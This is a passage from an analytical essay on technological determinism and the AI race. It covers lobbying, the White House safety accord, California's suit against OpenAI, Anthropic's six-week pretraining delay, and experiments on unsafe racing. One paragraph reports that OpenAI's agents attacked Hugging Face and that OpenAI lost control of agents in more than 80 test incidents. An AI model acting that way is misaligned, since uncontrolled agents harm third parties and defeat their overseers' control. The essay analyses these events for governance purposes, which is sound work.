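AI companies also try to influence the rules directly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they have used fear of China to do this since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

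Transformer doubts the lobbyists' account of the AI race with China. China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Zhipu, a Chinese company that does aim to build it, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but it also criticises Anthropic for invoking the race.

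California's governor vetoed SB 1047, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying may well have delayed and weakened California's rules, but it didn't prevent them.

The amount of lobbying also counts slightly against Lindblom's theory. If markets alone punished reform severely enough to deter it, companies would have little reason to spend $100 million on elections, so they presumably think that officials have a real choice.

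Governments can also use their power to discourage restraint. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The government was clearly willing to harm a leading AI company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it must avoid doing so, but it was punishing the company for setting limits.

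The White House also persuaded companies to accept some common commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with the president in September. The accord is voluntary, and the Blackburn example gives reason to doubt it, because a company could gain by doing less than the others. Audits would make this easier to detect if auditors see enough, but someone would still have to act on what they find. A common deadline also means no company has to bear the cost alone.

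California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

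If Bonta is right about the culture, a better-run company in the same market could have avoided the attack. That would weaken the claim that competition forces unsafe behaviour whatever leaders want, although competition may have helped create the culture. OpenAI's reply points to a shared problem, but all developers can share a technical problem that competition did not cause.

The suit's effect on incentives depends on the remedy. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If a court counted 80 violations, the combined penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The penalty would rise to $5 billion if the court counted a violation for each of a million misled users. The state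 also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the fines.

Lawsuits work best against harms that a company can afford to pay for. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that could never pay for such a disaster has less to fear from liability than it should, so governments also need rules that apply before a disaster happens.

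All of this makes it hard to argue that no one can change the rules within a country. It is less clear whether anyone will do so in time. Heilbroner argued that technology seems autonomous because public control of it is weak. Control of AI is still weak, since the accord is voluntary and no court has ruled on California's claims.

### Rivals with no common legislature

The potters could ask Parliament to bind all their British competitors, but no parliament has authority over rival states. Dafoe's observation that competition constrains people least in a well-regulated economy therefore gives little reassurance about competition between states. Brenner's lords are a closer precedent for that competition than his tenants. The lords did not depend on the market, but they had to keep improving their means of war because neighbouring lords were doing the same.

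All six companies in the White House accord are American, so a binding domestic law could still remove the pressure they put on one another and leave only the pressure from abroad. How much that pressure matters depends on the size of the country's lead and how much the law slows its developers. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a safety rule sets them back three months each year. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead disappears after two years. If they rely partly on copying American advances, they will slow down too, and the lead will last longer.

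Britain limited factory hours without waiting for other countries to agree. It could do so because it was the leading industrial power, and losing some cotton exports would not have exposed it to invasion. American leaders who believe that AI will decide the next war will be much less willing to limit it without other countries' agreement. Their public statements also affect what China does. Transformer reports that when the White House published a plan describing a race for "global dominance", a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

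States have sometimes made common rules without a common government. White phosphorus destroyed the jaws of workers who made matches with it, but governments hesitated to ban it while foreign manufacturers could take over the trade. In 1906 seven European countries signed a convention in Bern that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Britain joined two years later. Because of the import ban, manufacturers in countries that stayed out would lose customers, so competition now favoured the safer product. Manufacturers also had a good substitute by then, and no country's security depended on matches. Governments could similarly ban imports of AI products that have not passed a safety test. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad, but not on an army that builds a system for its own use.

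## Human choice under competitive pressure

The match convention existed because officials in seven countries decided to negotiate one. Critics of deterministic theories complain that such theories leave out decisions like this. Their complaint combines three claims, and a theory can be wrong about one of them and right about the others:

1. People could have acted otherwise.
2. If they had, the outcome would have been different.
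3. They are responsible for what they did.

Each of ten soldiers in a firing squad can refuse to shoot an innocent prisoner. If one refuses, the other nine will kill the prisoner anyway, but most people would still blame the soldiers who fired. By contrast, when a driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, steering away would have saved the pedestrian, but the driver couldn't do it, and no one blames him.

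Defenders of the race argument mainly deny that one executive's choice would change the outcome. They usually accept that an executive could refuse to release an unsafe system, but say that a rival would then release one. To refute the argument, a critic therefore has to show that refusing would make a difference, not just that executives can refuse.

### Marx, Thompson and Berlin

Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that people make their own history, but in circumstances they inherit rather than choose. The book is about Bonaparte's coup, which ended France's Second Republic. In a later preface, Marx said he had tried to show how the class struggle allowed a mediocrity to play a hero's part. Bonaparte made choices, but Marx thought French society explained why such a man could succeed. Marx's sentence about people making history is compatible with almost any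 view of how much choices matter, because it leaves open how much circumstances limit them.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser went much further and called history a process without a subject. He thought that people act as their positions in the economic structure require. The historian E. P. Thompson attacked this view in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978). He argued that people must use inherited beliefs and customs to interpret their circumstances before they can respond to them. English weavers who lost their livelihoods might petition Parliament, break machines or turn to religion, and one cannot predict which from the price of cloth.

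Perry Anderson, another Marxist historian, replied in 1980 that Thompson had not distinguished between different kinds of agency. Most people in history have pursued private goals, such as marrying or farming a plot. Some have fought over public matters within the existing order, and very few have tried to remake it. Anderson thought historians had to find out how much each kind mattered in a given period.

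This is a useful correction to Thompson, and it applies to AI. An engineer can choose to move from one AI company to another, but this doesn't change the race. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) tried to change its rules. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They accept much of the race argument and treat it as a reason to act together.

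In his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, Isaiah Berlin argued that if impersonal forces fix what people do, it makes no sense to praise or condemn them for it. He thought few determinists had noticed how much ordinary moral language they would have to give up, and he suspected that some people liked determinism because it relieved them of responsibility. He did not claim to prove determinism false.

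The philosopher Harry Frankfurt later gave a reason to doubt that people are to blame only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose a man decides to commit a murder, unaware that someone is ready to force him to do it if he hesitates. He couldn't have avoided the killing, but he did it for his own reasons, so he seems fully responsible. Similarly, an executive who releases an untested system to gain market share is responsible, even if her board would have replaced her with someone who would release it. She has a better excuse if she tried to delay the release and gave in only to prevent something worse. Berlin's suspicion applies most to people who cite the race as an excuse without checking whether they could have slowed down.

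### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble studied a case in which managers said technology left them little choice. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways of automating machine tools such as lathes and milling machines. With *record-playback*, a machinist made a part while the machine recorded the movements on tape and then repeated them. With *numerical control*, programmers in an office wrote the instructions from drawings. General Electric had a working record-playback system in the 1940s, but industry adopted numerical control.

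Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerically controlled machine tools largely because they moved decisions about the work from the shop floor to the office. The US Air Force also paid for much of the technology's development and bought more than 100 machines for its contractors. Noble found that factories still depended on skilled machinists to make the machines work properly.

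His study is good evidence that managers could have acted otherwise, because the alternative existed and worked, but weaker evidence that a different choice would have lasted. Numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make by hand, so record-playback was not a full substitute. The Air Force's money also protected numerical control from ordinary competition, so we don't know how a company that chose record-playback would have done against rivals in an open market. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many claims of this kind are probably overstated, because some technological paths were much more viable than others.

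*No True Scotland* collects premodern cases of societies developing surprisingly different technologies. It argues that the workable options were "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume", but also considers the objection that such cases are weak evidence about technology today. That objection is weaker against Noble's case. If an AI company says competition forced it to choose a particular design, Noble's case also suggests asking whether anyone tried the alternative and who paid for the design that won.

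### Close studies and broad ones

Noble worked from company records and interviews, and historians who work this way tend to find people making choices. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing on technology and found no consensus among scholars on determinism. Business historians stressed how technology determined the structure of modern companies, while labour historians described workers who weakened, changed or rejected the machines that managers tried to introduce.

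Misa mainly argued that scale accounts for much of the disagreement. Historians who take a broad view give machines a causal role, and he thought that historians who study a case closely could not do so. If he was right, we should be careful with both kinds of finding. A historian who covers three centuries in one book has no room for the designs that people abandoned, and one who studies a single factory can't see whether other factories ended up in the same place.

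Dafoe encountered the divide as a doctoral student at Cornell, where his department taught him that technological determinism was a straw man. He thought close studies suited questions like why the bicycle looks the way it does, but he wanted to explain broader patterns, such as how the German and Japanese economies returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the Second World War.

Dafoe's comparison with the tides suggests how both sides can be right. Every wave breaks differently, but a month of sea-level measurements shows the tide. His traffic analogy is closer to social life because drivers decide where to go. Any driver could leave home an hour earlier, but a planner can still predict the rush hour. Jackson and Pettit's program explanations work the same way.

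A traffic planner's forecast depends on having many drivers who decide separately. If each of 10,000 drivers has a 30% chance of crossing a certain bridge, the number who cross will almost certainly be between 2,850 and 3,150. If each of five AI companies has an independent 30% chance of releasing an unsafe system, there is a 17% chance that none will and a 16% chance that at least three will. With so few companies, a forecast of the group's behavior is reliable only if competition pushes each company's chance close to 0 or 1, or makes them all move together. Defenders of the race argument think competition does this, but the analogy with traffic doesn't support that claim.

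### "If we do not, someone else will"

Developers often tell their critics that someone else would build the technology anyway, as Barnett and colleagues do about automation. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a claim about what would happen if his company stayed out. That world could differ from ours in when the capability arrives, how carefully its builders work, and what other developers copy from the company.

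In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the example to argue that George's own commitments should count, whatever the consequences. The argument for taking the job depends on the other chemist's zeal, because George would achieve nothing for the world by accepting if his replacement would be just as reluctant.

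Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic with similar reasoning in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does, in which case stopping alone is a bad bet. To see what else matters, suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first if it stays in the race:

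| What Anthropic's presence does | Chance of a good outcome if it stays | If it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing except give it a chance of winning | 68% | 60% |
| Also speeds up the race, which costs every company 10 points | 58% | 60% |
| Speeds up the race, but rivals copy its safety work and gain 5 points | 61% | 60% |

Dearnaley's figures support staying only if Anthropic doesn't speed up the race too much. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks imitation between companies is powerful. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

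In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in the lead. This is a good objection because a company in second place might keep much of the benefit of being imitated while doing less to speed up its rivals. Amodei thinks the example is less effective when the company isn't leading, and neither gives figures that would settle the matter.

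Another problem is that every company can use Dearnaley's argument. If three companies each believe that they have an 80% chance of success and that each of the others has a 60% chance, at least two of them are wrong. But all three will join the race, and each can then cite the other two as proof that someone else would have built the AI.

The argument that "someone else will" if we don't also depends on who "we" are, since it may be true of one company but not of the whole industry. A company can usually replace one engineer within months. If a leading company closed, its rivals might hire its staff and win its customers, but they would lose a source of ideas. If every company able to build frontier AI stopped at once, no one could take their place for some time. According to a report described by Fudan University, a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, so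 laboratories in several countries should stop together, with verification.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a chance to examine one such choice. The company had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says it therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

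The delay supports the claim that people can act otherwise. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. OpenAI's earlier pause was less voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying, and the delay would be weak evidence of what competition allows. A third commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but if the delay was real and also convenient, an employee might see nothing to expose.

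The evidence on outcomes is less encouraging. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14 days' wait before using each new model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
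| The same wait, but 60–90 days | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommends the longer wait for legislation. Lifland's estimates assume that each wait applies throughout the period when AI is taking over its own development. He thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and he stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

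Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it, which could hurt the company and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

The figure of 2 to 3 days is a poor measure of how easily rivals can replace Anthropic. Lifland notes that the company continued its other research during the delay, so its own progress didn't stop. The figure also covers only timing. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. If the extra work prevents a theft, it could matter far more than three days. The figure also leaves out the delay's effect on other companies, which is hard to observe. OpenAI had already paused before Anthropic's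 delay, and shared alarm would explain both slowdowns about as well as imitation would.

Former OpenAI insiders have judged these pauses by what companies do with them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

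The delay makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that it has no choice. Amodei also says the company would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely, so he can't also say that competition leaves him no alternative to continuing. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop. Karpf (2026) had complained in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

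These criticisms are fair only if Anthropic could do more without losing too much and if doing more would help. A company that can manage a six-week delay may not be able to manage a year's. But Anthropic is responsible for its own conduct even if it can't control the whole race, because it decides how well to protect its own model whatever its rivals do. Many companies and governments share responsibility for the lack of a common rule.

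### How belief in a race can create one

The sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948 as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Each depositor behaves sensibly given what the others are doing.

The stag hunt between two AI developers can go the same way. With a 20% risk of disaster and the payoffs used earlier, each developer should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. Suppose both put the likelihood at 60%, so both are willing to pause. A minister then gives a speech about winning the race, and both estimates fall to 40%. Both developers now race, as each feared the other would, even though the technology and the payoffs haven't changed.

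Critics of the AI industry think something like this is happening. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* made that argument about the US Senate, and Fisher made it about business. Dafoe describes another version of the criticism, that talking about artificial general intelligence as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something different. The belief can also spread from one country to another, since Chinese advocates of safety rules had a harder time after the White House published a plan for global dominance.

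In an older example from the Cold War, John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 land-based missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more. The false belief helped start a build-up that both sides then had reasons to continue, though it was not the only cause, since Soviet leaders had also had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

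Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy fits competition between states better than competition between AI companies. American companies compete for customers and staff, and would still do so if everyone stopped calling it a race. The intentions of China's leaders are much less clear, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so American beliefs about them could more easily be wrong and provoke the behaviour they predict.

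Changing how people talk may not be enough to stop the process. Merton noted that bank failures became rare after the United States introduced deposit insurance, because depositors no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw their money. Insurance prevented this more reliably than calm speeches could have. The equivalent for AI would be a way for rivals to check that the others have slowed down.

A prediction can also prove false because people act on it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses "AI could wipe out the working class", a video Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, in connection with technological determinism. But someone who warns that AI will destroy jobs may be trying to get people to prevent it. Saying that disaster is likely if we carry on like this encourages people to act, while saying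 that it is likely whatever we do discourages them. Both statements can describe the same race, so a writer who means only the conditional warning should say so.

### When resisting the race wastes effort

Dafoe replies that critics who emphasise choice can send people into fights they will lose. He does not want to give reformers "a naive model of what's possible", since the system may counteract their efforts. If campaigners persuade one of five AI companies to stop selling a risky product, its customers may move to the other four, so that little changes beyond what that company does.

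Campaigners might reduce risk more by seeking a rule that binds all AI companies than by persuading one company to slow down. Suppose one campaign has a 50% chance of persuading a single company, which would reduce the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point. Another has a 5% chance of winning a rule that binds all the companies, which would reduce the risk by 20 points. On average, the first reduces the risk by half a point and the second by a full point. People who focus only on what individuals can do may choose the first because it is much more likely to succeed.

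Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would achieve more than a six-week delay in pretraining, because the wait applies to every new model and slows the research itself. He would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, even a company that behaves well can do only a small part of what is needed.

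This is a strong argument against relying on the conscience of executives, and one can accept it without thinking the race is unstoppable. Campaigns aimed at a single company can also help bring about a rule for all companies. A company that slows down and survives gives legislators evidence that such a rule would not ruin the industry. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used their position inside the companies to ask for government action.

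Dafoe's advice is also hard to follow without knowing which changes the system will prevent. In 1863 the Staffordshire potters could have concluded from decades of child labour that competition was too strong for them, but Parliament acted the next year. People who overestimate their influence will eventually see their campaigns fail, but those who underestimate it may never discover their mistake because they won't have tried.

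## How claims of historical necessity can be tested

The Staffordshire potters' success in 1864 showed that competition had not made reform impossible. If they had failed, competition would not necessarily have been the reason, because they might have campaigned badly. The philosopher Karl Popper thought claims of historical necessity are especially hard to test because history happens only once. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict where a society is going. Marx was one of his main targets.

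### Trends, laws and prophecies

Popper thought that explaining why a thread broke requires a law and some facts about the case. The law might be that threads of this kind break under any weight above one pound, and the fact that someone hung two pounds on this one. A trend is only a pattern in what has happened so far, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it. Marx expected the means of production to keep accumulating. Popper replied, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, that we should hardly expect this in a rapidly shrinking population. He accused historicists of "a poverty of imagination" because they could not picture their favourite trend ending. Wright's slow drift of productive power also depends on people keeping most of the improvements they find.

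Popper also pointed out that someone who had watched only one caterpillar could not predict that it would become a butterfly. Similarly, no one has yet seen how a race to superintelligence ends. But companies often face rivals that spend less on safety, so researchers can test most of the race argument's premises even if they can't test its conclusion.

Karl Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"), according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they know the conditions for their predictions hold, and because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor is close to a prophecy. The race argument is easier to defend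 as a conditional prediction: if rivals gain by skipping safety work and no one can change the rules, unsafe deployment will probably follow. Anyone who turns this into a forecast has to show that those conditions hold and will continue to hold.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) tests whether an AI race is under way. In a real race, it argues, governments would invest heavily, talent would not move between leading labs and countries, and developers would withhold many of their most advanced models from public download. None of these conditions held in mid-2025. They are reasonable signs of a race between states, but companies can compete fiercely while hiring one another's staff.

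Popper also argued that the future depends partly on what people will learn, which no one can know in advance. He did not think this ruled out all social prediction. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his view that economists can test their theories by predicting what will happen "under certain conditions". Popper's argument is weak against forecasts that do not depend on the details of a discovery. For decades, people correctly expected computer chips to get cheaper without knowing how engineers would manage it. The argument is stronger against the premise that safety takes time or money, because the amount it will take depends on methods that no one has found yet.

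*Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of Popper's book, asked who had ever held the theory Popper attacked. The question was fair in Marx's case, because he attached conditions to many of his predictions. But some of his followers held the theory. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes the Soviet philosopher Abram Deborin, who credited Marx with a new science that could "foresee the ways of future historical development".

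### How to rescue a theory honestly

Popper thought that Marx's original theory made testable predictions and that some of them failed. He objected that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which saved the theory but made it impossible to refute. *An examination of Sir Karl Popper's political philosophy* (1976) traces this concern to 1919, when he noticed that supporters of Marx and Freud found confirmation everywhere. Einstein's theory, by contrast, could have failed that year, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the Sun bends starlight.

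The British Marxist Cornforth (1968), in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, accepted that a scientific theory must forbid something. He replied that Marx's theory forbids uninterrupted economic development under capitalist ownership, just as the laws of thermodynamics forbid an engine that runs without fuel. He added that Marxists may correct their theories because scientists correct theirs.

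Cornforth's comparison with engines doesn't work, because he did not specify how long growth would have to last to refute the theory, or what would count as an interruption. If a capitalist economy grew for 50 years with four short recessions, Popper could call the theory refuted and Cornforth could call it confirmed.

Cornforth was right that people may correct a theory. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that even Popper did not think a single observation could prove a theory false, since the observation or some background assumption might be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the position they had calculated. This was a legitimate way to defend the theory because they might have found nothing there.

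According to Oddly Influenced (2026), Marxists had a norm against admitting that Marx was wrong, so they presented new theories as better readings of him. This made their corrections hard to recognise. It matters more whether their revisions led to new predictions that could fail than whether they were loyal to Marx.

### Two predictions that failed

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels wrote that workers sink deeper into poverty as industry advances. This turned out to be wrong. Real wages in Britain rose substantially in the second half of the nineteenth century, and workers in rich countries now live far better than they did in 1848.

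Oddly Influenced's *blind spot immiseration* (2026) restates the prediction in a weaker form, as a persistent fall in workers' share of what a country has, allowing for random fluctuations. The evidence is mixed. Workers' share of national income in rich countries was fairly steady for much of the twentieth century but has fallen in many of them since about 1980. A defender of the prediction would have to define "persistent", because without a time limit they could always say the fall will begin later.

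Marx assumed that machines would put people out of work fast enough to maintain a large pool of unemployed workers, whose competition for jobs would hold wages down. But new industries hired more people than he expected, and workers formed unions and won the vote. He wrote in *Capital* that his law is "modified in its working by many circumstances", but he did not analyse those circumstances there, so this qualification could make the law compatible with almost any result.

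Cornforth concedes that Marx once expected socialist revolution to begin in the most advanced industrial countries. It began in 1917 in Russia, where most people were peasants, and communists took power in China, another peasant society, in 1949. Britain never had a socialist revolution, and Germany's revolution of 1918 left its capitalist economy in place.

Marx assumed that the growth of industry would make workers more willing and more able to take power. British workers organised, but they mostly used their strength to win reforms. In Russia, the state collapsed during a war that was going badly. Both of Marx's predictions failed partly because workers could improve their position under capitalism. The race argument rests on a similar assumption, that no one can change the rules in time.

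Marx revised his view in 1882, when he and Engels wrote that a Russian revolution might be the signal for one in the West. Lenin's followers later argued that capitalism had become a world system and had broken at its weakest link. This would improve the theory if they could identify the weakest link before it broke, but the revised theory predicts nothing if "weakest link" just means the country where the revolution happened.

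### Rivalry between states and the spread of technology

Researchers can test a claim about history statistically if they have enough cases. In *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article in *World Politics*, Milner and Solstad asked whether countries adopt technology faster when their governments have more to fear from other states. They argued that new technology threatens established interests, which lobby against it, and that governments with serious rivals have more reason to overrule the lobbyists. Their argument is similar to Dafoe's theory.

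The study covered 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Its main test used 82,567 observations, each measuring the growth in one technology's use per person in one country in one year. The study stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so a country that replaced telegrams with telephones did not appear to be going backwards.

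To measure how concentrated power was, they took each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They combined the shares of all *n* states into an index:

**concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]**

The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. For example, four states with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an index of 0.6. The actual index varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

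Countries adopted technology faster when power was more widely spread among them. When concentration was one standard deviation below average, use of a technology grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over ten years, that adds up to growth of about 72% instead of 52%. The effect was about 20% larger when the analysis left out televisions and cash machines, which are little help against a foreign enemy. This supports the idea that governments were worried about their security.

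There are several reasons to doubt that the link is causal. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 190 separate values of it. Other worldwide changes, such as cheaper shipping, could produce the same pattern. When Milner and Solstad used one observation per year, the link remained, but controlling for the world's average level of democracy reduced it by about a third. Steel production and energy use also depend partly on technology, although the results held without them. Changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, and not the reverse, but Milner and Solstad accept that this evidence about timing does not establish cause.

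They add the case of Sweden, where parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. It agreed to fund them soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853, and a future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. This is good evidence that fear of other states can change policy, but weaker evidence for the index, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. They estimate that a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year.

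Milner and Solstad also did not measure safety, and a country can adopt a technology quickly without neglecting it. In their data, a kilometre of railway counts the same whether or not the trains are safe. They mention that governments sometimes use prohibitive safety standards to block a technology, so rivalry might lead governments to weaken such standards. But Sweden built its railways faster by spending public money, which did not require less care. A test of the race argument would need safety figures, such as deaths per million passengers.

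The study is also mostly about countries adopting technologies invented elsewhere. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for their 20 technologies, and they think their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge ones. They also suggest that a few dominant powers can collude more easily, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. The possibility of collusion is mildly encouraging if the most advanced AI remains concentrated in two countries.

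### A race that researchers can run again

Experimenters can repeat a race and change its conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. The rules were:

- A Safe choice moves a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps.
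- In each round, both players earn 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The game lasts at least five rounds, and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie share the prize.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk is the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

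| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. The findings about rivals and falling behind came from unplanned analyses, so they need to be tested again with new participants.

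The strongest of these findings is that players responded to their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, players with a larger lead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this tendency was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those with a larger lead tended to choose it slightly more often.

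The experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. Researchers would need to compare these players with others who developed the technology alone, or who shared the prize regardless of who finished first. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* varied the number of players from two to five, but the players were AI models. The seven models had no common strategy, and adding rivals had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the same game could change their choices. The results are therefore weak evidence of how human executives would respond to more rivals.

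### Three predictions of the race argument

If competition makes unsafe AI the expected outcome whatever leaders prefer, researchers should be able to find signs of this before a disaster happens.

| Prediction | How to check it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies put less effort into safety as rivals close in | Compare how thoroughly a company tests similar models when its nearest rival is two months behind and when it is eight months behind | It tests just as thoroughly when its lead is short |
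| Companies do more when a rule binds them all | Compare how well companies keep a promise made alone and the same promise under an enforced common rule | They keep both equally well, or break both equally often |
| Leaders with different values behave alike | Compare companies in similar market positions, or one company before and after a change of leader | Some leaders remain much more careful for years and their companies keep their place |

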